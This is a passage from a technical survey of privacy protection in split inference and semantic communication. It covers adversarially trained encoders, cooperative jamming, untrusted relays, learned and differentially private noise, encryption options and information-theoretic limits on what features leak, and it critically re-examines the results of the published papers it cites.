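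Erdemir, Dragotti and Gündüz (2021), in *Privacy-Aware Communication Over a Wiretap Channel with Generative Networks*, studied a case between the two. The receiver wanted a good copy of a picture of a coloured digit, while the eavesdropper wanted only the digit's colour and stroke thickness. Both attributes are part of the picture, so hiding them completely would spoil the receiver's copy. The encoder could send bits over four parallel channels with different error rates, and it was trained against a classifier that stood in for the eavesdropper.

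| Channel | Bits flipped, receiver | Bits flipped, eavesdropper | Colour inferred | Thickness inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 20% | 62.4% | 48.7% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.1% | 41.2% | 38.1% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 45.3% | 38.6% |

With three colours and three thicknesses, guessing either attribute would be right about 33% of the time if all were equally common. The encoder learned to put the most information on channel 2, where the receiver's copy was clean and the eavesdropper's was noisy. But the noise didn't hide everything, and the eavesdropper still learned most from channel 2. An eavesdropper who combined all four channels would do at least as well.

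In a test with a single channel, Erdemir and colleagues found that a stronger privacy penalty reduced the leak even when the eavesdropper received every bit correctly and the intended receiver did not. Picture quality also fell, because the encoder was leaving information out. A device can offer this kind of protection when the receiver doesn't need the attribute.

Separating private from public information and sending only the public part spares engineers from guessing the eavesdropper's signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Sun, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Aware Joint Source-Channel Coding for image transmission based on Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, note that earlier adversarial designs needed a separate network for each SNR the eavesdropper might have. Their encoder works this way regardless of the eavesdropper's SNR. They report that it lowered the eavesdropper's accuracy on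 private information by up to 20% compared with existing methods.

### SemProtector

*SemProtector* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2023), an early design for misleading an eavesdropper, consists of three modules that engineers could plug into a working system without changing the main encoder. The first encrypts the features with a key, the second repairs features that an attacker has tampered with, and the third, SemPriv, is meant to stop attribute inference.

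SemPriv is a network of six linear layers that takes the features and outputs a small *perturbation*, which the device adds to the features before transmission. During training, a simulated eavesdropper tries to classify the perturbed features, and SemPriv learns to maximise the eavesdropper's error. The receiver, unlike the eavesdropper, first turns the features back into an image, then classifies that image with a separate network. SemPriv barely affected the reconstructed image. The *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR), which measures how closely a reconstructed image matches the original, fell from 27.88 to 27.75 dB on MNIST digits and from 25.49 to 25.04 dB on CIFAR-10.

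That small loss is also a weakness, because an eavesdropper with a copy of the receiver's decoder and an equally good signal could rebuild the same nearly undamaged image and classify it. Liu and colleagues test reconstruction by an eavesdropper with that decoder, and the three modules together cut the eavesdropper's accuracy on MNIST from 98.3% to 13.4%. That drop could be due to the encryption module, so it is not evidence for SemPriv.

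No private attribute was specified in the experiments either. Each item in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the film-review dataset SST-2 has one label (the digit, the object or the sentiment), and the receiver was predicting that label.

### Training against an eavesdropper on the same link

In *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Communications via Multi-Task Learning and Adversarial Perturbations*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025) trained the encoder to resist an eavesdropper. Their device compresses an MNIST or CIFAR-10 image into between 32 and 256 radio symbols, each made of two numbers. The receiver uses the symbols to classify the image and to rebuild it. The eavesdropper receives the symbols over its own channel, with separate Rayleigh fading and noise, and tries to predict the same class using a classifier with the same architecture as the receiver's.

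Training alternates between the eavesdropper and the legitimate pair (the encoder and the receiver's networks), as in censoring. A loss term with weight *w* rewards the pair for the eavesdropper's errors. Both links' SNRs vary at random during training, so the encoder is trained for many conditions.

Without the penalty, the eavesdropper's accuracy rose with its SNR until it matched the receiver's. With a larger *w*, the eavesdropper's accuracy stayed below the receiver's over a wider range of SNRs. The penalty reduced the receiver's classification accuracy only slightly. With 256 symbols on CIFAR-10, it lowered the PSNR of the receiver's reconstructed images by at most 0.31 dB at *w* = 1 and 1.55 dB at *w* = 10.

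The gap in accuracy between the receiver and the eavesdropper reflects real protection when the eavesdropper has the weaker signal. If both have the same SNR, their received signals follow the same probability distribution, because both pass through the same kind of fading and noise. An eavesdropper with a copy of the receiver's classifier would then be right as often as the receiver. With a better signal, it could add noise until its signal resembled the receiver's, so it need never do worse. Any gap when the eavesdropper's signal is at least as good as the receiver's is therefore due to the eavesdropper's poorly trained classifier.

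The alternating training may cause that failure by leaving the eavesdropper always learning an outdated code, as in the earlier sign-swapping example. Training a new eavesdropper on the frozen encoder would reveal this, as would giving the old one the receiver's weights.

### A perturbation aimed at the eavesdropper

The same study also tested a defense that leaves the encoder and receiver unchanged. While the device transmits, a friendly transmitter called a *cooperative jammer* sends a weak signal that alters the transmission in the ways most likely to mislead the eavesdropper's classifier. Ordinary jamming would drown out the transmission for both the eavesdropper and the intended receiver.

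Suppose the eavesdropper and the receiver each use a classifier that computes a score from two features and outputs "yes" if the score is positive. The eavesdropper's score is 2*z*₁ − *z*₂, the receiver's is *z*₁ + *z*₂, and the device sends (0.5, 0.2). The scores are 0.8 and 0.7, so both classifiers output "yes". The jammer may change each feature by up to 0.3. If it lowers the first by 0.3 and raises the second by 0.3, the features become (0.2, 0.5). The eavesdropper's score drops to −0.1, which changes its output to "no", while the receiver's score stays at 0.7.

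The *fast gradient sign method* moves every number one fixed step in the direction that most increases the eavesdropper's error. *Projected gradient descent* takes several smaller steps and recalculates the direction after each, keeping the total change within the limit. In Sagduyu and colleagues' tests, both methods widened the gap in accuracy, and projected gradient descent widened it more. More steps widened it further, but with few symbols the benefit soon levelled off because the jammer had fewer ways to confuse the eavesdropper without also confusing the receiver.

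In the example, the jammer succeeds because the two classifiers use different weights. If the eavesdropper switched to the receiver's weights, the perturbation would have no effect. In a real room, the jammer's signal also reaches the two listeners through different channels, so it can disrupt one much more than the other. But to exploit this deliberately, the jammer needs some information about its channel to the eavesdropper, which a silent eavesdropper doesn't reveal.

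The sender also has to know the eavesdropper's classifier, or train a good substitute. In a design by He and colleagues that uses diffusion models for secure transmission, a sender that knows the eavesdropper's network and goal adds a targeted perturbation, which lowers the eavesdropper's accuracy at labelling the images to around 0.2. A sender without this knowledge, which is the more likely case in practice, adds ordinary random noise.

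### An untrusted relay

A relay is harder to defend against than a distant eavesdropper, because the system needs the relay to receive a good signal. *Semantic Leakage and Privacy Preservation in Relay-Assisted Semantic Communications* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) considers a relay that forwards features faithfully but also tries to classify the images, again from CIFAR-10. The source transmits once, and both the relay and the destination receive the signal. The relay then processes its copy and sends it on, which gives the destination a second signal to work from, while the relay has only one.

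Reducing the transmission power or adding noise at the source didn't help, because both listeners got worse together. The researchers then trained the whole system against the relay's classifier, in the same alternating way. Both studies plot their accuracies as curves, which changed as follows.

| Study | Change | Intended receiver's accuracy | Eavesdropper's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct link | Eavesdropper's SNR rises, no penalty | Unaffected | Rises to match the receiver's |
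| Direct link | Larger penalty | Little change | Falls, most clearly at low SNR |
| Relay | SNR rises, no penalty | Rises | Rises equally, sometimes higher |
| Relay | 32 → 256 symbols, no penalty | Rises | Rises |
| Relay | Moderate penalty | Falls slightly | Falls significantly |
| Relay | Very large penalty | Falls noticeably | Gap stops growing or shrinks |

Shorter messages therefore gave no selective protection. The penalty worked best at high SNR, where it could be larger before the destination's accuracy suffered.

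Unlike the receiver on the direct link, the destination has a second signal that could give it a real advantage over the relay. But the relay's reconstructions suggest that much of the gap does not reflect such an advantage. After the protective training, the relay's pictures were almost as good as the destination's, differing by at most 0.54 dB in PSNR and 0.018 in structural similarity. Sagduyu and colleagues call this protection "stealthy" because the relay recovers an intact picture but can't identify what is in it.

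A relay that can rebuild the picture can pass it to an ordinary image classifier. If the destination's copy shows a recognisable horse, a relay's copy of nearly the same quality probably does too. The training penalised only the success of one classifier that read the radio symbols directly, so the encoder could avoid the penalty without removing the horse from the signal. Running a standard classifier on the relay's reconstructions would show how much of the protection remains.

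### A secret preamble

Chi and colleagues give the receiver a secret, so that privacy does not depend on the eavesdropper's position or the weakness of its classifier. Radios start each transmission with a *preamble*, a known sequence that the receiver uses to measure the fading. If the sender transmits *L* and the receiver gets *hL*, the receiver divides by *L* to find *h*. It then divides the rest of the signal by *h* to recover the features.

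DeepGuard multiplies part of the preamble by secret values *V*. An eavesdropper who expects the standard preamble measures the fading as *hV* instead of *h*, so dividing the received signal by this estimate gives *z*/*V* instead of the features *z*. If *V* is 2 at some frequency, every feature sent at that frequency comes out half as large as it should. The intended receiver knows *V* and measures the fading correctly.

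In over-the-air tests on MNIST, the receiver recognised 98.4% of digits. The eavesdropper recognised 7.2%, compared with about 10% for guessing, even though it had a better signal than the receiver and the same decoder. The digit was again the task label rather than a private attribute, but the distortion affects all the features, so it should make private attributes harder to infer too.

That eavesdropper did not adapt to the altered preamble. In tests of image reconstruction, an eavesdropper that trained on intercepted signals did somewhat better, and it could gradually learn to compensate if *V* stayed fixed. The sender therefore switches among eight sets of values in an order that only the receiver can follow. But with only eight sets, an eavesdropper who learned them all, for example from a stolen device, could try each in turn and keep the most plausible result.

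Other designs use a longer key inside the networks. *Leakage-Aware Encrypted Semantic Communication with Key-Conditioned Signal Perturbation* (2026) tests one such design. The receiver and the eavesdropper have the same kind of channel at the same SNR, so any difference in their results can come only from the key and the decoders. The paper claims practical privacy, not cryptographic secrecy.

### Stronger eavesdroppers and richer data

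Tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 can't show whether these methods protect race or health, because the images have no such labels. As with CLAD, that would take a test on faces. The results may also get worse on realistic photographs. Sagduyu and colleagues found CIFAR-10 harder to protect than MNIST, which they attribute to the richer features its images need.

In both alternating-training studies, each simulated eavesdropper also had only one antenna and a small classifier with two hidden layers. A real eavesdropper could use several antennas to get a cleaner signal, or start from a large pretrained network. Sagduyu and colleagues list pretraining, side information and attribute inference among the things still to test.

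A system that appears private under one attack can fail under a stronger one. In *When Eavesdroppers Reason*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents direct an attack on an undefended system that transmits photographs of faces. The eavesdropper had the encoder but did not know the fading on its own channel. The agents repeatedly adjusted their estimates of the face and the fading, discarded implausible results and used an image generator to sharpen promising ones. At 0 dB, where the noise is as strong as the signal, conventional reconstruction attacks almost never recovered a face that a recognition system would match to the original. The agents succeeded 30% to 50% of the time at 0 dB, and more than 75% of the time at 5 dB and above.

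## Adding noise, differential privacy and encryption

A device can add random noise to its features before sending them. Engineers can look for suitable noise by experiment or calculate how much is needed for a mathematical guarantee of privacy. Encryption instead hides the features completely from anyone without the key, so its value depends on who has to hold the key.

### Noise that a network learns

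Random noise usually damages the task along with everything else. Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues (2019), in *Shredder*, looked for noise that the task could tolerate. They left the trained network unchanged and added a noise vector *n* to the features. They then adjusted *n* by gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, to minimise

(classification loss) − α Σ|*n*ᵢ|.

The first term keeps the server's predictions accurate and the second rewards large noise, so the noise grows mainly where it has little effect on the server's output. Engineers with labels for a private attribute can add a term that penalises noise that still lets a classifier predict the attribute.

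An observer could subtract a fixed noise vector, so Shredder draws new noise for each input. After training, it fits a Laplace distribution to the learned noise values and ranks the features from largest value to smallest. The device then draws new values from the distribution and assigns them to the features in that order. Mireshghallah and colleagues repeated the training to get 20 distributions, and the device picks one at random for each input.

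Across six networks, the estimated mutual information between input and features fell by 72% on average, while accuracy fell by 1.58 percentage points. (The paper gives the average as 74.70%, but that is the figure for one network.) One network predicted gender from photographs of celebrities, and its estimate fell from 28,732 bits to 7,269. The private attribute was which of 24 celebrities the photograph showed. Specifying this takes at most 4.6 bits, so the noisy features could still reveal it. The noise made an identity classifier fail more often, but Mireshghallah and colleagues do not report training a new classifier on the noisy features, as a real observer would.

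The recorded order also makes the noise more predictable than it looks. Suppose the device draws 10,000 values from a Laplace distribution centred on 0 with a scale of 1. The value three quarters of the way up the ranking will almost always be within 0.04 of 0.69. The recorded order gives the value at that rank to the same feature every time, so that feature's noise barely changes. An observer who extracted the 20 orders and distributions from the app could try subtracting each of the 20 nearly fixed noise patterns.

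The same group's later system, Cloak (2021), identifies the parts of the input that the task needs and replaces the rest with constants. The constants reveal nothing about the user, but the parts Cloak keeps may still reveal private attributes.

### A guarantee for one bit

*Local differential privacy* limits what any observer can learn, however good its attack. A randomised encoder *M* satisfies it if, for any two inputs *x* and *x*′ and any set *S* of possible outputs,

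P(*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε · P(*M*(*x*′) ∈ *S*).

The number ε is the *privacy budget*, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. (A common relaxation adds a small probability δ to the right-hand side.)

Suppose the device sends a single bit, reporting the true value with probability 0.9 and the opposite value otherwise. A report of 1 then has probability 0.9 if the true bit is 1 and 0.1 if it is 0. The ratio of these two probabilities is 9, so ε = ln 9 ≈ 2.20, or log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 in bits.

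No report can change the observer's odds by more than a factor of 9. An observer who thought both values equally likely can become at most 90% sure. If the bit marks a medical condition that 5% of users have, a report of 1 raises the chance that the user has it to 32%, as in the earlier example of a feature pattern nine times as common among people with the condition.

Differential privacy limits what an observer can infer, whatever classifier or auxiliary data the observer has, even about attributes that nobody thought to list. For example, the probability that people of one race produce a given report is an average over all their inputs. If the probabilities for any two inputs differ by a factor of at most 9, so do the averages for any two races. The task label is also a fact about the input, so the guarantee also limits how well the server can predict it. A theorem on least-privilege learning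 formalizes this conflict between privacy and prediction.

Repeated messages weaken the protection. The budgets of separate releases add up, as Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026) explain in *SoK: Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy*. If the device reports the same medical bit twice with independent noise and both reports are 1, the ratio is 81, and the chance of the condition rises from 5% to 81%. If the bit is fixed, the device can avoid this by storing its first report and sending it again. A camera that sends features for every frame, or a language model that sends them for every token, has new inputs each time, so its total budget keeps growing.

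### From one bit to a feature vector

Features can be arbitrarily large, so no fixed amount of noise could hide the difference between every two inputs. The device therefore has to limit them first:

1. If the feature vector is longer than a chosen length *C*, shrink it to length *C*. This is called *clipping*. Any two clipped vectors are at most 2*C* apart.
2. Add a random vector *n* whose probability density is proportional to exp(−ε‖*n*‖/2*C*), where ‖*n*‖ is its length.

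If two clipped vectors produce the same output, their noise vectors are as far apart as the clipped vectors are, which is at most 2*C*. The output's probability densities under the two clipped vectors therefore differ by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

The average length of this noise is 2*Cd*/ε, where *d* is the number of features. With *C* = 1 and the budget of 2.20 from the one-bit example, the average is 0.9 for one feature, 58 for 64 features and about 3,700 for the 4,096 numbers that Mistral 7B produces for each token. The features have a length of at most 1. Much of the noise points in directions the task classifier ignores, but with 64 features the typical noise along any one direction is still about 7, far larger than the signal. Gaussian noise grows more slowly, with the square root of *d*, but gives only the relaxed guarantee with δ.

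The same problem appears if the 64 features are yes-or-no answers and the device randomises each one separately. To stay within a total privacy budget of 2.20, it can use only 1/64 of that budget on each answer, so it sends the true answer 50.9% of the time. An encoder that sends fewer numbers needs less noise, which is why InfoDecom removes information before adding noise.

Companies use local differential privacy to collect statistics because noise from many users partly averages out. Even then, the loss of accuracy is large. Capano and colleagues mention a Google system that failed to detect a signal common to a million users, despite billions of reports. A server making a prediction about one person from one message cannot average out the noise.

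The definition also gives a quick way to check reported budgets. If a task has ten equally common classes, no server can be right more often than e^ε/(e^ε + 9). Guo and colleagues added Laplace noise to radio features with budgets of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.9, and one of their tasks was CIFAR-10, which has ten such classes. If the budget covered the whole feature vector, accuracy could not exceed 21% at 0.9 or 10.5% at 0.05, and guessing gives 10%. A system with a small budget and high accuracy must therefore be using a weaker definition, such as one that counts each feature separately.

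### Noise in language-model features

Systems for text often use a definition of privacy that depends on distance. In *d*χ-privacy, the probabilities that two inputs produce the same output can differ by a factor of up to e^(η × distance), where η takes the place of ε, so only words with similar embeddings must be hard to tell apart. If η is 100 and two embeddings are 0.1 apart, the factor can reach e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Values of η therefore aren't comparable with ordinary privacy budgets, or even between models whose embeddings have different scales.

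*Split-and-Denoise* (Mai, Yan and colleagues, 2023) applies this definition to a service that computes text embeddings. The user's device looks up the vector for each token, adds noise, clips the result and sends it. The server runs the rest of the language model and returns an embedding of the whole text, which the noise has distorted. A small network on the device then repairs the embedding. It can do this better than the server could because it has access to the original tokens and the exact noise. The server trains this network in advance on public text with artificial noise.

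The table shows task accuracy with BERT Base, whose token vectors have *d* = 768 dimensions. The average noise length before clipping is *d*/η, or 7.7 at η = 100 and 1.5 at η = 500.

| Task | η = 100 | η = 500 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 68.8% | 69.4% | 75.1% |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 66.7% | 68.8% | 72.8% |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? (MRPC) | 68.9% | 72.5% | 74.2% |
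| Does one text imply the other? (RTE) | 59.2% | 61.0% | 61.6% |

The table has no majority baseline against which to judge these seemingly small losses. About 70% of CoLA's sentences are grammatical and about two thirds of MRPC's pairs are paraphrases, so always giving the more common answer would do about as well as the protected model at η = 100. With GPT-2 Small at η = 1, accuracy on MRPC was 68.8%, but AUROC was 0.542, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The repair step does help. On QQP with BERT Base at η = 100, AUROC was 0.675, compared with 0.513 to 0.535 for three earlier methods.

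Mai and colleagues tried to predict the gender of people who wrote tweets from the noisy token vectors. With the BERT models, the attack was right about half the time for every η up to 1,500. This indicates strong protection only if the attack was a good one, and the results for another model, T5, suggest it may not have been. Recovery of T5's tokens rose from near zero once η passed about 0.1, but gender inference began to improve only at around 600. An observer who can recover the words can also read whatever they reveal about gender, so the gender attack probably missed information that was available between those two values of η.

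Liu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *PrivTune*, choose the direction of the noise as well as its size. Their system is for fine-tuning a language model, but the device sends noisy token features much as it would in ordinary use. For each token, the device calculates a shift that would make the features less like those of its closest neighbours and more like those of tokens a few steps further away. It then adds random noise centred on this shift, and the amount of noise depends on the token's importance to the task.

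With Llama-3 classifying the sentiment of financial news, attribute attacks succeeded about 10% of the time and task accuracy was 95.32%. A competing method with similar accuracy let the attacks succeed about 50% of the time. Liu and colleagues do not give the budget for this result. They do give budgets for attacks that recover the text, in a test on film reviews:

| Budget | Text-recovery attacks succeed | Task accuracy |
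|---|---|---|
| ε = 10 | 8.28% | 89.81% |
| ε = 40 | 41.18% | 93.48% |
| ε = 80 | 51.42% | 95.74% |
| No protection | 82.64% | 96.27% |

The 10% figure for attribute inference is hard to interpret, because Liu and colleagues don't say which attribute of the financial news the attacker infers or how often a blind guess would be right. If the attribute had two equally common values, 10% would be as serious a leak as 90%, because the attacker could reverse every answer and be right 90% of the time. They also assume that the attacker doesn't know how the device adds noise. An attacker who did know could train on examples with the same kind of noise.

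PrivTune's formula, as printed, also does not satisfy the formal privacy definition. It gives different tokens different amounts of noise, so an unusually large noise value is much more likely to come from a token with a wide spread than from one with a narrow spread. The definition requires a limit on the ratio of these likelihoods for every pair of inputs, but the ratio grows without limit as the noise value gets larger.

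### Limits on reconstruction

Carlini and colleagues proved in 2021 that encoding data this way cannot give both strong differential privacy and useful features. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, therefore aim for a weaker guarantee, that no attacker can reconstruct the input accurately. They prove that the average squared error per input value is at least

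(1/*d*) Tr[(*F* + *S*)⁻¹],

where *d* is now the number of values in the input. The matrix *F* measures how strongly the features respond to changes in the input, relative to the noise. *S* describes how tightly the attacker's prior knowledge of typical inputs already constrains the answer. Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal.

In the simplest case, each direction in the input has its own precision, and the bound is the average of one divided by each precision. If an input has two directions with precisions of 100 and 1, the bound is (0.01 + 1)/2 = 0.505. An earlier bound used only the total precision, which gives 2/101 = 0.02. The new bound is higher because it accounts for the direction that the encoder barely preserves. Hwang and colleagues also derive a version for noiseless encoders that consistently discard some directions. In their experiments, no attack beat the bounds at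 the settings they recommend.

Like other reconstruction scores, this bound can be high even when an attribute leaks almost completely. Suppose the input is 1,000 independent values, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the private attribute is whether the first is positive. If the encoder sends the first value almost exactly and nothing else, the bound is 0.999, compared with 1 for an attacker who sees no features. Hwang and colleagues suggest a practical privacy score, the logarithm of the no-features value divided by the bound, where lower scores mean better protection. This encoder scores 0.001. In their image experiments, reconstructions scoring below 0.01 mostly showed little recognisable content.

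They recognise this problem and illustrate it with handwritten digits. An attacker who knows only the label can output the average image of that digit, which often looks surprisingly like the original. They did not test attribute inference.

One of their theorems could be adapted to attribute inference. It bounds the error in any smooth function of the input, and they apply it to a measure of how similar two images look to people. An evaluator could instead choose a smooth score for race or illness, but would have to name the attribute first. A bound on the error in that score also doesn't directly limit how often an observer guesses the right category.

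### What encryption hides, and from whom

Link encryption hides the features from eavesdroppers and relays but not from the server. *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses AES-GCM, a standard encryption method that also detects tampering. Besides the features, which it decrypts, the server receives the user's chosen language and each token of the reply, which the device sends back for checking. The server can therefore infer things about the user from the reply itself.

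Radio systems that use joint source-channel coding can't easily use ordinary encryption, because they deliberately let noise alter the features slightly, and a standard cipher needs the receiver to get every bit right. Guo and colleagues recommend simpler methods that tolerate errors, such as shuffling the features in an order set by a secret key. Shuffling doesn't change the values, so an observer could still draw inferences from how large or varied they are. The server can also still read the features, as it can when the radio waveform is perturbed.

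*Homomorphic encryption* lets the server compute on features it can't read. The device encrypts the features and keeps the secret key. The server adds and multiplies the encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted answer, which only the device can decrypt.

*Secure multi-party computation* divides the work between two or more servers, none of which has the actual features. Suppose a feature is 7 and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. The device sends a random number, 83, to server A and 24 to server B, because 83 + 24 = 107, which ends in 07. Neither number alone reveals anything about the feature. To multiply the feature by a weight of 3, server A calculates 249 and keeps 49, while server B calculates 72. The device adds the results and gets 121, which ends in 21, the correct answer. A neural network also needs operations such as setting negative numbers to zero, which require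 the servers to exchange messages. The features stay private only if the servers don't combine their numbers.

*Trusted hardware* decrypts the features inside an enclave, a protected part of a chip meant to keep out even the server's operator, and computes on them there as ordinary numbers. Protection depends on the chip keeping the enclave isolated, and Mireshghallah and colleagues point to attacks such as Spectre and Meltdown, which have broken through similar hardware barriers.

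| Method | Eavesdropper | Server's operator | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link encryption | Sees no features | Sees the features | The operator |
| Homomorphic encryption | Sees no features | Sees no features | The encryption scheme |
| Multi-party computation | Sees no features if the links are encrypted | Sees only random-looking numbers | That the servers don't cooperate against the user |
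| Trusted hardware | Sees no features | Sees no features if the isolation holds | The chip's maker and the code in the enclave |

The last three methods can also hide the answer from the operator, which noise and censoring can't do in ordinary split inference. This suits a user who wants a private diagnosis, but it doesn't help if the operator needs the answer, as a city does when its cameras count pedestrians. Someone then has to decrypt the answer, and whoever does learns everything it implies.

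### What computing on hidden features costs

Cunningham, writing in February 2026, says that homomorphic encryption, multi-party computation and trusted hardware often slow transformer models by a factor of 100 to 1,000. At that rate, a 50-millisecond calculation would take 5 to 50 seconds, and a language model must repeat it for every token. This is a general estimate, not a measurement from Cunningham's own system. Capano and colleagues report that servers can be 1,000 times slower when training a model on encrypted data than on ordinary data, but training involves different work from running a finished model.

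A single range is also misleading for three such different methods. Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation replace each simple operation with much more calculation or communication. Trusted hardware runs the ordinary operations, so its speed depends mostly on the protected chip. A processor enclave can be slow for a large network. Cunningham cites a design called SecureInfer that runs only the sensitive operations in the enclave and sends the rest to an ordinary graphics processor, which handled 3.7 times as much work as running everything in the enclave. Newer data-centre graphics processors can run in a protected mode, so the work doesn't need to be divided this way, and the slowdown should be far less than a hundredfold.

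## What no useful encoder can hide

Encryption can keep features secret from a server that never needs to read them, but in ordinary split inference the server reads them, so some leakage is unavoidable however well engineers train the encoder. How much leaks depends on whether the encoder has to hide one attribute chosen in advance or every attribute at once.

### One named attribute

Suppose the features reveal nothing about a private attribute with two values. The server computes its predictions from the features, so the predictions can't reveal the attribute either, and the server must answer "yes" equally often for both groups. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, work out what this costs. If the true answer is "yes" for a share *p*₁ of one group and *p*₀ of the other, and the server answers "yes" for a share *r* of each, its error rates are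 at least |*p*₁ − *r*| and |*p*₀ − *r*|. Together they come to at least

|*p*₁ − *p*₀|.

In the chest X-rays described earlier, about 88% of the images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. If an encoder hid the tube completely, the server's error rates for these two groups would add up to at least 77%, so the server would be wrong for at least 38.5% of one group.

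An encoder can have high overall accuracy and still be wrong for most patients in a small group. In these images, 88% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Suppose an encoder sends the correct diagnosis for every patient without a tube. Among patients with a tube, it reports a collapsed lung for only one in eight of those who have one and for none of the others. Both groups then get positive reports 11% of the time, so a report doesn't reveal whether a patient has a tube. Only about 7% of the images show a tube, so the reports would be right for some 94% of all images but wrong for 77% of the patients with tubes.

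If the label is equally common in both groups, the bound is zero. In UTKFace, the gender split is nearly the same across races, so the bound can't explain why gender classifiers leak race. A phone that could work out the gender itself could send that one bit and reveal almost nothing about race. Protection is therefore possible in principle, but training may not find such an encoder, and the phone may not be able to run it.

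Engineers usually reduce a leak without removing it. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2019) studies this case using the *inference advantage*, which is how much more often the best attacker answers "yes" for people who have the attribute than for people who don't. A one-bit report that is right 90% of the time gives an advantage of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The advantage is still 0.8 when only 5% of users have the attribute, a case in which the inference gain was zero.

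The server's prediction is one possible attack, so its "yes" rates in the two groups can differ by at most the attacker's advantage. The two groups' error rates therefore add up to at least |*p*₁ − *p*₀| minus the advantage. For the X-rays, if an encoder leaves attackers an advantage of 0.4, the total error is at least 0.37. Zhao and colleagues' bounds use another measure of the distance between the groups and are weaker. With no leakage, the better of their two bounds guarantees a total error of at least 0.24, while the simpler argument above guarantees at least 0.77.

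Zhao and colleagues also compared nine training methods on census records and UTKFace, and none hid the attributes while keeping full task accuracy. Adversarial training offered the best compromise, while methods based on differential privacy could reduce accuracy much more. For each of the other methods, the researchers used the loss of an attacker they had trained to calculate a minimum error for any attacker. That loss is never lower than the true remaining uncertainty about the attribute, so a badly trained attacker would make the guarantee look better than it is.

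### Hiding one attribute completely

The one-in-eight encoder is useful but reveals nothing about an attribute that correlates strongly with its task. Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026), in *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, call this *non-trivial* perfect privacy, meaning that the features depend on the task label but are statistically independent of the private attribute. Non-trivial perfect privacy is impossible if the input helps predict the label only through what it reveals about the attribute. For example, if the private attribute is a gene, and no other part of the genome helps predict a disease, then features that reveal nothing about the gene can't help predict the disease.

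An encoder can nearly always send something about the input that is independent of the private attribute, though it may not be useful. *On Perfect Privacy* (2017) gives the exact condition in terms of a matrix with one column per input, which lists the probability of each attribute value given that input. Such an encoder exists if and only if the columns are linearly dependent, which they must be whenever there are more inputs than attribute values. Two different mixtures of photographs can then contain every race in the same proportions, and the encoder can signal which mixture a photograph belongs to.

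Hiding one attribute also doesn't have to remove much information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* shows that if the input determines the attribute, features that hide it completely can keep at most *H*(*x*|*s*) bits about the input, which is the uncertainty left about the input once the attribute is known. If the input is 1,000 fair bits and the first is private, the limit is 999 bits, and an encoder reaches it by sending the other 999. For a race variable with four values, the limit is at most two bits below the full information in the photograph, though on some datasets no encoder can reach the limit.

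A radio link also limits message length. Zhong and colleagues show that this limit causes no loss above a certain length, and they give an algorithm for designing the encoder below it. The algorithm requires a complete table of probabilities for inputs, labels and attributes, which nobody has for photographs.

### Least privilege

In 1975, the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that every program and user have only the access needed for the job. Several machine-learning researchers later applied this principle of *least privilege* to encoders, proposing ones whose features would serve the task and reveal nothing else. Stadler and colleagues defined this idea so that they could test whether it is achievable.

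Their first attempt limited the inference gain for every attribute except the task label. This is too strict, because someone can always invent an attribute that differs from the label in a handful of cases, and any useful features will reveal it. The second version therefore allows whatever the label reveals by itself, the fundamental leakage. Features satisfy least privilege with parameter γ if, for every attribute *s*,

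P(best guess of *s* from *z* and *y* is right) / P(best guess of *s* from *y* is right) ≤ 2^γ.

With γ = 0, the features add nothing to the label, and with γ = 1 they can at most double the observer's chance of being right. The definition covers attributes that the input only makes more or less likely, such as an illness that sometimes shows in a person's face.

(The term has since acquired another meaning. *No More, No Less* (2026) applies "least privilege" to restricting how much of a language model's internal computation is available for a request. That limits what the model can do for a user, and does not address what an observer could learn from its features.)

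### Maximal leakage

Checking every possible attribute one by one would take forever. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, found a shortcut. They define the *maximal leakage* from *x* to *z* as the largest inference gain that *z* gives about any attribute of *x*, and prove that it equals

log₂ Σ max *p*(*z*|*x*),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs *z* and the maximum over all possible inputs *x*. For each output, one finds the input most likely to produce it, then adds up those probabilities.

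Take the device that reports one bit correctly with probability 0.9. It has two possible outputs, and the likeliest input produces each with probability 0.9, so the maximal leakage is

log₂(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.85 bits.

No attribute of the user becomes more than 1.8 times as easy to guess. The bit itself reaches this limit when its two values are equally common, because the observer's accuracy rises from 50% to 90%.

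Now let the bit mark a medical condition that 5% of users have. The inference gain about the condition is zero, as before, but the maximal leakage is still 0.85 bits, so some other attribute must account for it. Issa and colleagues' proof constructs one by a method they call "shattering". Give every user with the condition the number 20, and every other user a random number from 1 to 19. All 20 numbers are then equally common, and a blind guess is right 5% of the time. An observer who guesses 20 after a positive report and 1 after a negative one is right

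0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 × 1/19 = 9%

of the time, which is 1.8 times as often.

Three measures of the same one-bit report give quite different figures:

| Measure | Value | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (equally common values) | 0.53 bits | The average reduction in uncertainty about the bit |
| Maximal leakage | 0.85 bits | The inference gain about any attribute, averaged over reports |
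| Local differential privacy | 3.17 bits | The change in the observer's odds after any single report |

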